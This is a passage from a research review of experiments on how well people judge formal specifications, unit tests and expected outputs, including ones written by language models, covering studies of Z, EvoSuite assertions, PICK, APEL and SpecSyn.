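Earlier research studied people trained in Z, the set-based notation a language model used to write the contract in Farchi's banking example. In four experiments, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998, *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*) gave 120 staff, students and software professionals a few lines of Z and asked them which of four conclusions followed. Participants had used Z for 4.6 years on average.

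The experiment they report in detail had 40 participants and tested "if … then" rules. One rule in Z stated that if a shape is a circle, then the colour after an operation is not blue. Participants learned that the colour was not blue and had to say what followed about the shape. Nothing follows, because the rule does not say what happens to other shapes, but on some questions of this kind up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway. Accuracy depended on the type of inference:

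| Given "if P then Q" and | What follows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 98% |
| not Q | not P | 83% |
| Q | nothing | 85% |
| not P | nothing | 73% |

Participants were right 90% of the time when the rules described realistic systems and 79% when they described colours and shapes. But in the other experiments, people often did better on the abstract versions. Siu and colleagues, who review this work, explain that realistic names can lead readers to reason about the real thing instead of the formula.

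People who had used Z for longer were more accurate (correlation 0.41). Neither Staats and colleagues nor Kaufman and Murali had found such an effect for programming experience. The findings are compatible if practice with a notation helps people read it but years of programming do not make them better at judging specifications.

The wording of a rule mattered too. Vinter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers and applied it to a missile system rule that says that if the missile is not at its target, the report is "miss". According to the model, an expert who knows that the report is "hit" would fail to conclude that the missile is at its target 4.4% of the time. If the rule is reworded to the logically equivalent "if the report is 'hit', the missile is at its target", the expert's failure rate falls to 0.5%. These figures are rough, because the model explains only 18% of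 the variation in people's answers.

In one task of an earlier pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that peer reviewers could easily miss such mistakes, because they are likely to make them too.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, concluded more optimistically that people can understand specifications after modest training. They gave short tests to 25 computer science students who had spent about two months learning Z. The students saw a specification and some input data, and chose the result from a list. They were right 89% of the time on questions about mathematical symbols and 79% on "if … then" rules. Rewriting such a rule as "not P, or Q" made almost no difference (82.5% compared with 83%), so the researchers saw no need for writers to avoid "if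 … then" rules, but accuracy fell to 66% when one rule contained another. Siu and colleagues object that the participants were all in a formal methods course and that the best scores came from recognising symbols.

The students did worst, at 63%, on operations with incomplete specifications. In Z, if an operation's specification doesn't mention a variable that the operation may change, the variable can take any new value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specification like a program, in which a variable keeps its value until a statement changes it. Greenman and colleagues saw the same assumption in LTL, where some students wrote formulas as if a light would stay as it was unless the formula changed it.

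Because of this assumption, the reader doesn't notice when a specification is weak. The reader fills any gaps with sensible behaviour, but a program can meet the specification and still do something else. For example, a contract for a bank transfer that doesn't mention the other customers' accounts would look complete to such a reader, although it allows the transfer to empty them.

### From the public and robots to programmers

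Neither accuracy figure for signal temporal logic is a good estimate for programmers. Only 13 of the 62 people in the first experiment and 7 of those in the second rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Programmers might do better because they work with conditions every day, and the readers of Z, who had relevant training, were right about 85% of the time on the "if … then" questions. But those questions took a single step of reasoning and listed the possible conclusions, while the experiments on robot plans required people to search for an answer.

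Two results suggest that programmers would have similar trouble with such a search. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers also approved about half of the flawed specifications and were just as confident when they were wrong. In Siu's experiment, people who knew formal methods did only slightly better than the rest. A lack of technical knowledge therefore explains at most part of the difficulty.

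Checking a robot formula is similar to checking a function's postcondition. A reader can show that the formula is weak by finding a losing path that satisfies it, and that the postcondition is weak by finding a wrong output that satisfies it. The search is often easier for a function, because the reader considers one result instead of a sequence of 30 moves. But it may also be harder, because the game had the same simple, explicit goal for every formula, while a programmer may not have worked out exactly what a function should do.

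Programmers can also do things the participants could not, such as run the code or use a model checker to find a counterexample. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to real robots. They suggest changing the task by letting people choose among several specifications instead of approving one, and by showing example runs next to each formula. The PICK experiments, covered in a later section, set out to compare similar approaches. Programmers may even be at a disadvantage in some respects, because they are used to assuming that nothing changes unless a statement changes it. That assumption is correct for most code they read, but people without the habit may be less likely to overlook what a specification leaves open.

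## Experiments on judging tests and expected outputs

A test should be easier to judge than a formula because it describes a single run, so a reviewer can work out the right output and compare it with the expected one without reasoning about any other case. But a reviewer who correctly approves a test that expects `has_close_elements` to return True for the list [1.0, 2.8, 3.0] and a threshold of 0.5 has not checked how the function should treat repeated numbers.

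### Confirming an output or supplying one

In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave three short Python tasks to 15 programmers, all Microsoft staff or PhD students. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written two tests. In one condition, participants saw a test with its expected output and decided whether a correct program should pass it. In another, they saw only the input and supplied the output. In a control condition, they saw no tests. Each person worked under all three conditions, on a different task each time, so only about five people judged each test in each condition.

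The table shows one test from each of two tasks.

| What the function should do | Input | Output in the test | People who saw the output | People who supplied the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0 | [1, 2, 4, 6] | 0 (right) | all approved it | half answered 0, half answered 3 |
| Return True if the text is two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore | "Hello_world" | True (wrong) | all rejected it | four of five answered False, one answered True |

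On the third task, everyone judged the tests correctly in both conditions.

Fakhoury and colleagues report that people who saw the output made no mistakes, whether the test was right or wrong. However, GPT-3.5 got only two tests wrong, both for the underscore task, and about five people judged each. With ten rejections out of ten, the underlying false acceptance rate could still be as high as about a quarter. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers approved 51% of the flawed assertions.

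For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], half of the people who worked out the answer themselves got it wrong, but nobody who saw the right answer, 0, objected to it. Seeing 0 may have prompted people to reread the words "starting from 0", or they may simply have agreed with a plausible number. If so, some of them would also have approved a test that expected 3, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not catch such a mistake.

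The software used people's answers to discard programs, so a wrong answer could eliminate correct ones. Answering 3 eliminated all of them. Even so, people who judged tests picked the right program more often (84%) than people who saw no tests (40%). People who supplied outputs picked it 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control condition. These figures reflect both people's judgement and the software's filtering.

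Reviewers may see far more wrong outputs than these participants did. *DeCon* found that 62.4% of the test assertions that four language models wrote for HumanEval were incorrect, though newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Its filter detected more than 64% of the incorrect assertions.

### Crowd workers judging assertions against documentation

An older experiment with more judgements counted both the wrong tests that people accepted and the correct tests that they rejected. For *CrowdOracles*, Pastore, Mariani and Fraser (2013) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay, to judge tests from EvoSuite. This tool generates inputs for a Java class, runs the class, and writes assertions that record what it returned. The researchers used classes with known faults, so some of the recorded outputs were wrong. For example, one test created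 a new stack and asserted that it was not empty.

Workers saw the test and could open the documentation of each method it called, but the task did not include the class's code. For each assertion, they chose one of four answers: it is right, the documentation is not enough to judge it, it should be removed, or it is wrong and should be replaced with an assertion they typed in. The simple set had 50 assertions about Java's `Stack` class, which is well documented. The hard set had seven assertions about two open-source libraries with more complex classes and less clear documentation. Twenty workers judged each assertion.

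The researchers first gave nine of the simple assertions to unscreened workers. These workers chose the right answer 38% of the time and recognised only 20% of the wrong assertions, fewer than if they had picked one of the four answers at random. The researchers then required workers to pass a short test with three similar assertions. The table shows the results for those who passed.

| | Simple set | Hard set |
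|---|---|---|
| Wrong assertions approved (false acceptance) | 57 of 428 (13%) | 12 of 55 (22%) |
| Right assertions rejected (false rejection) | 46 of 572 (8%) | 32 of 85 (38%) |
| All judgements that were right | 90% | 69% |

These rates are approximate because the counts do not quite match the design. The simple set had 23 wrong assertions, so 20 workers should have made 460 judgements of them, but the count is 428.

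The screened workers did much better on the simple set than the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. The material was easier, since most programmers know that a new stack is empty, and the screening removed people who could not do this kind of task. On the hard set, workers made more false rejections than false acceptances, the reverse of the pattern for general assertions. They derived an expected value from the documentation and rejected the assertion if its value differed. In one test, a program created a table with 174 as its first argument, which the documentation describes as a capacity hint. Workers expected the table to have a capacity of 174, but the correct value was 3.

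Pastore and colleagues also tested whether a vote among workers could correct individual mistakes. They accepted a verdict if at least 60% of the workers agreed on it. On the simple set, five workers reached the right verdict for 93% of the assertions and a wrong one for 4%. Twenty workers reached no wrong verdicts on that set, but 6% of the assertions had no verdict. On the hard set, 20 workers still reached a wrong verdict on two of the seven assertions. Adding reviewers helps when people make different mistakes, but not when the same unclear documentation misleads most of them.

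Workers who recognised a wrong assertion usually knew the right output too. In the simple set, 87% of the replacements they typed were correct.

### Tests that assert a bug

A developer who reviews a generated test often has the code in view as well as the documentation, and the code can make a wrong test look right. Suppose that a program for `has_close_elements` compares values instead of positions. For the list [1.0, 1.0] and a threshold of 0.5, it returns False, although the right answer is True. A tool that generates tests from this code may then produce this one:

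```
assert has_close_elements([1.0, 1.0], 0.5) == False
```

A reviewer who reads the code and the test together finds that the code looks for two different values, finds none and returns False, as the test expects. The reviewer then runs the test and it passes. The code, the test and the passing run all agree because of the same faulty comparison, so they count as one piece of evidence. To see the mistake, the reviewer has to ignore the code and work out the correct output from the description.

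EvoSuite produces such a test whenever its input triggers a bug, because it records whatever the program does. A language model can work out the right output from a method's name and purpose, but it also uses the code as evidence of what the programmer wanted. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often the code misleads the model. They had 11 models write tests using 318 Java methods with real bugs from open-source projects, and the fixed versions. They ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

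One of the Java methods should compare two pieces of text by content alone, so "abc" stored as a `String` should equal "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`. The buggy version returns false when the types differ. A model that saw this version wrote a test that expects false for this pair. A reviewer who knows that Java's built-in comparison also returns false when the types differ could easily find the test reasonable.

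The researchers ran each test on both versions of the method. The table shows the average number of tests per model when the model had seen the buggy code.

| Passes on the buggy code | Passes on the fixed code | Tests | What the test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2,043 | does not reveal the bug |
| yes | no | 138 | asserts the bug |
| no | yes | 104 | exposes the bug |
| no | no | about 1,256 | is wrong for another reason, or may not compile |

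Only 3.8% of the tests assert the buggy behavior, but they are hard to find because they pass, and they make up just 6% of the tests that pass on the buggy code. Tests that expose the bug are equally hard to notice among the failing tests. A developer who investigates the failures would find the program at fault in about one case in 13, and might soon start to blame the tests. Many tools keep only tests that pass. On buggy code, this filter removes every test that exposes the bug and keeps every test that asserts it.

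When the same models saw the fixed code instead, an average of 16 tests asserted the bug and 304 exposed it. Seeing the buggy code therefore caused most of the bug-asserting tests. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most bug-asserting tests from buggy code (correlation 0.90). This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation between the shares of tests was still 0.72.

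The models wrote better tests when they could not see the code. Zhao and colleagues had each model first describe what the method should do, then write tests from the description alone. The share of tests asserting the bug fell from 3.8% to 2.7%, and the share exposing it rose from 3.0% to 4.5%. When the models had both the description and the code, the share asserting the bug barely changed. Human reviewers might also do better if they worked out the expected output before looking at the code, but the study had no human participants. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, recommends checking expected outputs against specifications or with developers.

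The experiments that required participants to assume the code was right cannot measure how often people approve a test that asserts a bug, because approving one would have counted as correct.

### Whether generated tests help people find bugs

In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with 97 participants in total. Participants wrote tests for Java classes that could reasonably take up to an hour to test. In the first experiment, whose participants were mostly from a university, each person either started from tests generated by EvoSuite or wrote all their tests by hand. In the second, each person did both, with different classes.

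Each class contained five planted faults. The researchers ranked possible faults by how many random tests detected them and chose one from each of five levels of difficulty, so not all were obscure. Documentation described each method's intended behaviour. EvoSuite generated its assertions from the faulty class, so a tester could find a fault by noticing that an expected output contradicted the documentation.

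The tool increased coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, by up to 300%. But people who used it found no more faults than people who wrote tests by hand. The tool's users seemed to spend most of their time analysing its output. Their finished tests also did not always catch more mutants, which are copies of the code with small deliberate faults, so the extra coverage did not reliably protect against later mistakes.

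A generated test that runs a faulty line exposes the fault only if someone rejects the test's expected output. The result suggests that participants often failed to reject it, but they may also have run out of time before they reached the relevant tests. Pastore and colleagues asked workers to judge each assertion without seeing the code, and the screened workers rejected 87% of the wrong assertions in the simple set. The studies don't show that seeing the code caused the difference in performance, because the tasks differ too much and neither team varied what people could see.

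*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) compared 30 people who used a language model to help write tests with 48 people who had done the same task by hand in an earlier experiment. The people with a model wrote 59 tests each on average and together found 33 distinct defects, while the earlier group averaged 27 tests and found 24 defects. But the people with a model also kept many wrong tests. The researchers ran all 1,780 tests from this group on a version of the program without the planted defects and inspected 158 that failed there, about 9%. Most of these rejected correct behaviour. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

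*TerzoN Human in the Loop Software Testing with a Composite Oracle* reports a randomised trial in which 14 professional engineers exposed 72% more bugs with a new tool, TerzoN, than with fast-check, a popular testing tool. TerzoN shows side by side whether a program crashes, whether it satisfies general properties, and whether it returns the expected output for examples. It also detects some inconsistencies between these checks, which can alert a tester to a wrong expected output that would look correct on its own.

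Both studies counted bugs, so their results don't separate the effect of people's judgement from the effect of the inputs a tool chooses. Kaufman and Murali wrote in July 2026 that there was a "dearth of research" on how developers understand oracles written by language models.

### Using single tests to judge general assertions

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, compared working on general assertions first without any tool and then with tests that reveal an assertion's flaws. They reused the Java classes from the Korean studies of Daikon's invariants and chose nine assertions, some from Daikon and some from people. Three were over-restrictive, four were weak and two had neither flaw.

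In the first experiment, 33 master's students and six professional developers each judged six assertions in 30 or 45 minutes, far more time per assertion than the Korean participants had. They could call an assertion over-restrictive, weak or free of both flaws, or answer "I don't know". Here too, they judged the assertions against what the code currently did.

| Kind of assertion | Called over-restrictive | Called weak | Called free of flaws | "I don't know" |
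|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-restrictive | 21% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Weak | 17% | 27% | 33% | 23% |
| Neither | 22% | 18% | 45% | 16% |

Only 29% of all answers were right. Excluding the "I don't know" answers, 37% were right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The most common mistake was to call a weak assertion flawless. Participants approved 45% of the flawless assertions, 33% of the weak ones and 26% of the over-restrictive ones, so their approval was some evidence that an assertion was flawless.

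Professional developers were right 47% of the time and students 25%, a statistically significant difference. Time spent working in industry also correlated with accuracy (0.41), whereas experience had made no difference in the earlier studies of invariants and assertions. However, there were only six professionals, all from one research institute, and they gave 36 answers in total.

In the second experiment, 29 other people had to repair two flawed assertions in the `StackAr` class, knowing which kind of flaw each had. Fourteen worked by hand, and the other 15 used OASIs, a tool that searches for a test that shows the flaw. For an over-restrictive assertion, OASIs looks for a test on which the assertion fails when the original program runs. For a weak one, it changes the program and looks for a test on which the changed program goes wrong but the assertion still passes.

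All 15 people with the tool fully repaired the over-restrictive assertion, compared with six of the 14 who worked by hand. The weak assertion, which was harder to repair, stated only that after a program removes the top item from a stack, the item's old position is empty. A full repair also has to require that the stack's counter drops by one and that every other item stays the same. Five people with the tool managed this, and nobody working by hand did. Five of the other tool users had a version that stopped looking for flaws before the last condition, so five of the ten people who had the tool's complete output succeeded.

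Most people who worked by hand added the condition on the counter but not a correct condition on the other items. The students who read Z specifications made a similar mistake when they assumed that an unmentioned variable keeps its value. A test in which another item changes but the assertion still passes reveals the problem.

The tool cannot determine whether the program or the assertion is wrong in the run it shows. If the program has a bug, a person who trusts the code will loosen a correct assertion to accept the bug. When Jahangirova and colleagues first tried the tool on open-source libraries, they found four real bugs in Apache Commons Math, and the library's developers then fixed them.

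## Experiments that compare formulas with concrete examples

The experiments described so far tested formulas and single cases on different people and tasks, so they don't show whether people judge formulas or single cases more accurately. A few studies have compared both forms on the same task. The most direct comparison is *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), which tested regular expressions, access-control policies and linear temporal logic (LTL).

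### Reasons to doubt direct approval

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In September 2025, Prasad and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a regex that recognises dates in the format dd-mm-yyyy and got this one:

```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

Here `[1-9]` means one digit from 1 to 9, `|` means "or", and `\d{4}` means four digits. The first pair of brackets allows 01 to 12 and the second allows 01 to 31, so the regex requires the month first. It rejects 22-04-2012, which is a valid date in the requested format. When they asked for a version that also excludes impossible dates, they got a regex about four times as long. The longer regex is grouped incorrectly, so it accepts "05" alone as a date.

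Prasad and colleagues argue that a developer probably could not inspect an expression like the second one. Even with a shorter one, the developer may misunderstand the notation, and the model may have learned the same misunderstanding from its training data. People also tend to confirm things just to get on with their work, as they do with security warnings and medical alerts. A perfect model would not solve the whole problem, because some requests have no single right answer. People disagree, for example, about which countries belong to "North America".

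An alternative tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas instead of one. It finds concrete cases on which the candidates disagree and shows them two at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each case. Each answer counts for or against every candidate, and a candidate drops out after two votes against it. The process ends when one candidate has enough support or none is left.

### Regular expressions and access-control policies

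For both languages, the researchers recruited three groups of 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants said they had programming experience. The control group read a description and a list of candidate formulas, then chose one, said none was right, or said they were unsure. The other two groups used PICK, but only one of them could see the candidates. An answer counted as right if the participant ended up with the right candidate, or with none when all the candidates were wrong.

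The cases were strings for regexes and requests for access control policies. A policy permits or denies each request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a student's submitted assignment.

The table shows the share of people who got each problem right. A dagger marks scores significantly higher than the control group's.

| Problem | Chose from a list of formulas | Judged cases, formulas visible | Judged cases, formulas hidden |
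|---|---|---|---|
| Regex: words made of a and b | 22% | 60% † | 72% † |
| Regex: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% † |
| Regex: dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 70% † | 66% † |
| Regex: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% † | 70% † |
| Policy: grading | 46% | 68% † | 66% |
| Policy: firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged cases scored higher than the control group in all 14 comparisons, by 4 to 50 percentage points, and eight of the differences were significant. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. With a correction, the results for the word and date problems (p < 0.001) would still be significant, but marginal ones, such as the result for grading (p = 0.043), would not.

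On the word problem, the control group did about as well as random guessing. The description asked for words of at least two letters, made only of a and b, with a b in every even position. The most common wrong choice, made by 19 people, was `((a|b)b)+`, which matches one or more pairs of letters that each end in b. It is too restrictive because it rejects words with an odd number of letters, such as "aba", though it seems to fit the description at first glance. Someone judging the string "aba" only has to check that its second letter is b.

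Experience with regexes helped little. None of the 13 people in the control group who said they used regexes regularly solved both the word and the date problems. In the paper's breakdown by experience, regular users got about 44% of the four problems right, and everyone else got about 39%.

Seeing the formulas next to the cases made no significant difference either. Still, 44 of the 50 people in each PICK group said that the list of formulas was or would be useful.

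### When every candidate is wrong

The date problem most closely matches the situation that worries researchers, in which a model has produced only flawed specifications and the reviewer has to notice. In the control group, 13 of 50 people said that no candidate was right, 5 were unsure, and 32 chose a flawed regex. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, stops at day 30 in months that have 31 days and allows day 31 in months that have 30, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. It has the right months and day limits but pairs them wrongly, much as every word in the description of `common` had a counterpart in the faulty assertion.

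Most people who judged strings eliminated all four candidates, which was the right result. Their scores of 70% and 66% may be somewhat too high, however, because a participant who eliminated every candidate through careless answers would also count as accurate on the date problem. In pilot studies, a single vote against a candidate removed it, and many participants eliminated all the candidates, so the researchers began requiring two votes.

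In the policy study, every problem had a right candidate, but people who used PICK were two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with no policy. When people in the control group made mistakes, they mostly chose a policy that was similar to the right one but permitted too much or too little. Prasad and colleagues consider this difference important because a user with no result knows that something is wrong, while a user with a slightly wrong policy may not find out until much later. They noticed the pattern only after the study and did not test its statistical significance.

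### Temporal logic and the comparison with trained people

In an LTL experiment, 50 people judged traces, which are sequences of states that end in a loop. Each trace was a picture of red, green and blue lights turning on and off. Participants did not need to know LTL and never saw the formulas.

This study had no control group that read formulas. Instead, it used problems from two earlier studies in which people trained in LTL had written formulas for the same descriptions. The candidates were the formulas those people had written, including the wrong ones. For example, one candidate for "red is on in exactly one state" was the formula from the work of Greenman and colleagues that also allows two flashes.

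The novices found the right formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56%). In two earlier studies, trained participants had written a correct formula 43% (104 of 240) and 44% (59 of 134) of the time. The paper concludes that novices with PICK match trained participants, and a test on the pooled results confirms that the novices were at most 10 percentage points worse.

Most of the novices' advantage came from one of the three problems, "red is on in exactly one state", on which they did significantly better than both earlier groups. The other two problems showed no significant difference, and some tests were inconclusive about whether the novices were at most 10 points worse.

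The novices also had an easier task. They had to recognise behaviour, and the correct formula was always among the candidates, while the trained people had to write one from scratch. Greenman and colleagues found that people make about twice as many mistakes when writing LTL as when reading it. The study therefore shows that people who don't know LTL can reach a correct formula more than half the time, but it doesn't show that judging traces is more accurate than reading formulas.

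Participants who reached the right answer typically judged 8 traces when there were three candidate formulas, 16 when there were seven and 14 when there were nine. More candidates did not always require more judgments, because each judgment counted for or against every candidate.

### What the gains depend on

The case-judging groups probably also spent more effort. Prasad and colleagues do not report times, because they could not tell whether participants were doing other things during the study. In Hurley and colleagues' robot experiment, people who drew example paths took about twice as long as the control group but did not become significantly more accurate, so extra time alone does not guarantee better judgement. The results probably differ partly because Hurley's participants had to think of the revealing example themselves, whereas PICK supplies it. Prasad and colleagues cite research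 showing that people recognise things more easily than they produce them.

PICK's usefulness depends on its candidates. If it offered several candidate assertions for `has_close_elements` and only some mishandled repeated numbers, the list [1.0, 1.0] would distinguish them. A user would only have to know that two equal numbers are close together to reject the faulty assertions. If all the candidates made the same mistake, they would agree on that list, and PICK might never show it to the user.

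It also works only with languages for which a tool can compute where two candidates differ and find an example there. This is possible for regexes and LTL, and for access-control policies if the tool limits the number of people and resources it checks. No tool can do it for arbitrary Python assertions, although running candidates on many inputs would find some of the differences.

The cases must also be small enough for a person to judge. An access request has the same few parts however long the policy is, and a short trace can distinguish long LTL formulas. The policies in the study were short because participants in the control group had to read several versions. The advantage of judging requests over reading policies would probably be larger for policies of hundreds of lines.

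The descriptions in all three studies were clear enough to have one right answer. The researchers left out badly worded requests because they could not define a right answer for them. The participants were therefore comparing cases with a text, as in most earlier experiments.

Alloy is a specification language whose tool can draw examples that satisfy a specification. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) argues that judging these examples doesn't suit specifications that developers keep revising, because it requires constant human intervention. PICK reduces this work by storing the user's answers and applying them to new candidates when the user rewords the request.

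### Database queries

Cases are harder to judge in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), 11 university students with no SQL experience helped choose queries for 240 English questions. For each question, the language model Codex proposed up to 16 distinct queries. A tool called APEL then built a tiny database and ran the queries on it, and the students chose the result they thought answered the question.

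One question asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query looked up the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. APEL can expose the mistake with a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither Alice owns both. The mistake is much harder to see by reading the query.

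APEL does not discard a query after one unfavourable answer. It multiplies the query's weight by the probability that a person would give that answer if the query were right:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(answer | query is right)

The tool initially used a model in which a person knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Suppose that two queries are equally likely and that the person can choose either query's result or "none of the above". If the right result is shown, the person picks it with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 and each of the other two options with probability 0.1. One answer in favour of the first query raises its probability from 50% to 89%. A second raises it to 98%, but if the second answer instead favours the other query, both return to 50%.

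The assumption was close to reality, since students chose the right result 72% of the time. After combining their answers, APEL selected a right query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The database experts who originally wrote queries for these questions also got 75% right. The experts did better on easy questions (93% compared with 83%) and the students did better on hard ones (73% compared with 63%).

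This is not a clean comparison between reading queries and judging results. The experts had written their queries years earlier without suggestions from a model, and had preferred short ones. Two of the researchers used APEL themselves to determine the correct answers, which may have made them better at finding the kinds of expert error that APEL reveals. Zhong and colleagues assume that even experts would struggle to choose between the queries by reading them, but did not test this.

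Some students complained that the task was boring or that it required sums such as 170,115 + 50,456. Others spent a long time on vague questions, such as how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two Kyles. Prasad and colleagues left SQL out of their study partly because a person has to compare a query's result with the tables it came from, but can judge a string on its own.

### English descriptions of programs

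Another alternative to a formula is a description of it in structured English. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared such descriptions with questions about concrete results. The tool in the study, FlashProg, extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few examples, and the tool finds many programs that fit them but may differ on the rest of the file.

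The 29 participants, most of whom could program, extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of shopping results and a laboratory log. They worked with three versions of the tool. The basic version only showed the extracted data. The second added an English description of the program, such as "extract the second line", with alternatives for each part. The third showed questions about places where the programs gave different results, for example whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The researchers then checked 31 values they had chosen in advance as easy to get wrong.

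Both additions significantly reduced the number of errors without slowing participants down. Participants slightly preferred the questions, which surprised the researchers because users of earlier tools had asked to see the programs. When Microsoft let users of a related tool see the program the tool had produced, one expert user wrote, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

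Mayer and colleagues think people preferred the questions because the tool asked them unprompted, whereas the English description helps only someone who has already noticed a mistake. If so, the choice of cases may matter as much as their being concrete. A person who had to find the ambiguous author name without help might do no better than one who read the description.

### Changing only the notation

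Some of the difficulty of formulas might come from the way people write them. Chapman, Wang and Stolee (2017), in *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension*, tested this by comparing regexes that describe the same strings. For example, `tri[a-f]3` and `tri[abcdef]3` both describe "tri", then a letter from a to f, then 3. The 180 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had passed a short regex test. For each of ten regexes, they judged whether five strings matched and wrote a matching string of their own.

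Depending on the regex, people judged between 54% and 95% of the strings correctly. The notation made a significant difference to this score in only 3 of the 41 pairs the researchers analysed. Two of these involved numeric codes in place of ordinary characters. For example, people were right 94% of the time about `(:|;)`, which matches a colon or a semicolon, but only 66% of the time when the regex wrote those characters as codes. With about 30 people per regex, the study could have missed smaller effects.

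These results agree with those of Siu and colleagues, who found that an English version or a decision tree did not help people judge temporal-logic formulas. Avoiding obscure symbols is worthwhile, but readers must still work out everything a formula allows. PICK users skip that step because they compare each string with the description instead of interpreting the regex.

Chapman and colleagues also checked whether people understand common notations best. They counted how often each notation appeared in nearly 14,000 regexes from Python projects. For most groups of notations, the most common one was also the best understood, but for optional repetition the less common one was understood better. People judged 90% of the strings correctly for `(deedo|deedodo)`, which spells out both options, and 77% for `(deedo(do)?)`, a style programmers use far more often.

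### Claims of readability without readers

In a survey reported in *Regexes are Hard* (2023), 70% of developers disagreed that regexes are more readable than other code. But researchers still sometimes assume that new specification languages are readable, as Siu and colleagues found for temporal logic.

A recent example is *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026), which presents a tool that turns an English request into a specification in a language based on Dafny's. Lee and Heo write that users can "easily check" that the specification reflects their intent, because the tool builds it from small named parts. On programming problems from two benchmarks, the tool generated 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as the methods they compared it with. The results they list don't show whether anyone can tell its correct specifications from its incorrect ones.

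One of Lee and Heo's own examples shows why this needs a test. The task is to decide whether one bomb, which destroys every wall in its row and column, can clear a grid. Part of the specification, `ValidPos`, states that the bomb's position lies inside the grid. The task numbers rows and columns from 1, but Lee and Heo describe a faulty version of `ValidPos` that numbers them from 0, as programming languages usually do.

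A reader of the top level of the specification sees the name `ValidPos` in both versions. The name describes what the part should do, so it may reassure the reader as an explanatory comment would. Comments did not significantly improve accuracy in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. The tool detects the faulty version with a concrete example, a one-cell grid where the only possible position is row 1, column 1.

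## Evidence from practice: ratings, acceptance rates and errors found after review

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the specifications, so they knew the right answers. In practice, users rate the output of new tools, engineers accept or reject tests that a model wrote, and developers vet tests before publishing them. Usually nobody knows how many of the tests or specifications under review were flawed.

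### Ratings of generated specifications

The tool SpecSyn uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. In the *SpecSyn* user study, 17 master's and doctoral students rated specifications of 14 functions. All had at least three years of programming experience and had taken courses that covered the specification language and its verifier. For each function, they compared the output of four tools and a human-written reference, without knowing which was which. They scored each specification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program is meant to do.

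The table shows the average ratings next to two automatic measures. "Correct" is the share of a tool's conditions that the verifier accepted. "Matched" is the share of the reference conditions for which the tool produced an equivalent. Both measures cover all 50 programs in the study's benchmark, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures the function | Correct | Matched |
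|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 67% | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 94% | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 83% | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 97% | 76% |
| Human-written reference | 3.99 | 3.95 | | |

The students noticed very weak specifications. AutoSpec often produced trivial conditions, for example that a loop counter stays between 0 and n, and the students gave it the lowest possible rating over 70% of the time. They did better than the participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, whose completeness ratings correlated weakly with mutant scores. One reason may be that each student rated five specifications of the same function and so could see what a fuller one looked like. A programmer who receives a single specification from a model has nothing to compare it with.

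Among the three best sources, however, the ratings no longer followed the automatic measures. About one in six of SpecGen's conditions was wrong, and it matched only 60% of the reference conditions, but the students did not rate its specifications significantly differently from the reference ones. They may have missed the errors and omissions, or noticed them and not minded. SpecGen may also have done better than usual on these 14 functions, since the researchers picked functions for which every tool could produce a specification. The researchers did not compare the ratings of individual specifications with their correctness, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

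The students gave the reference an average rating of 3.95 for capturing the function, although the researchers used it as the standard of correctness. A rating of 4 therefore cannot mean that a specification is 80% right, or that the rater found a flaw in it. Their ratings reflected a general impression, and a specification with one wrong comparison can make as good an impression as a correct one. The model's assertion for `has_close_elements` would probably get a high rating from anyone who missed its two errors.

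The researchers point out that ratings of SpecSyn's accuracy varied less than ratings of any other tool's, which suggests that the students agreed with one another. But they may have made the same mistakes, as most participants did with some of Daikon's invariants. The students also compared the specifications with code rather than with their own intentions.

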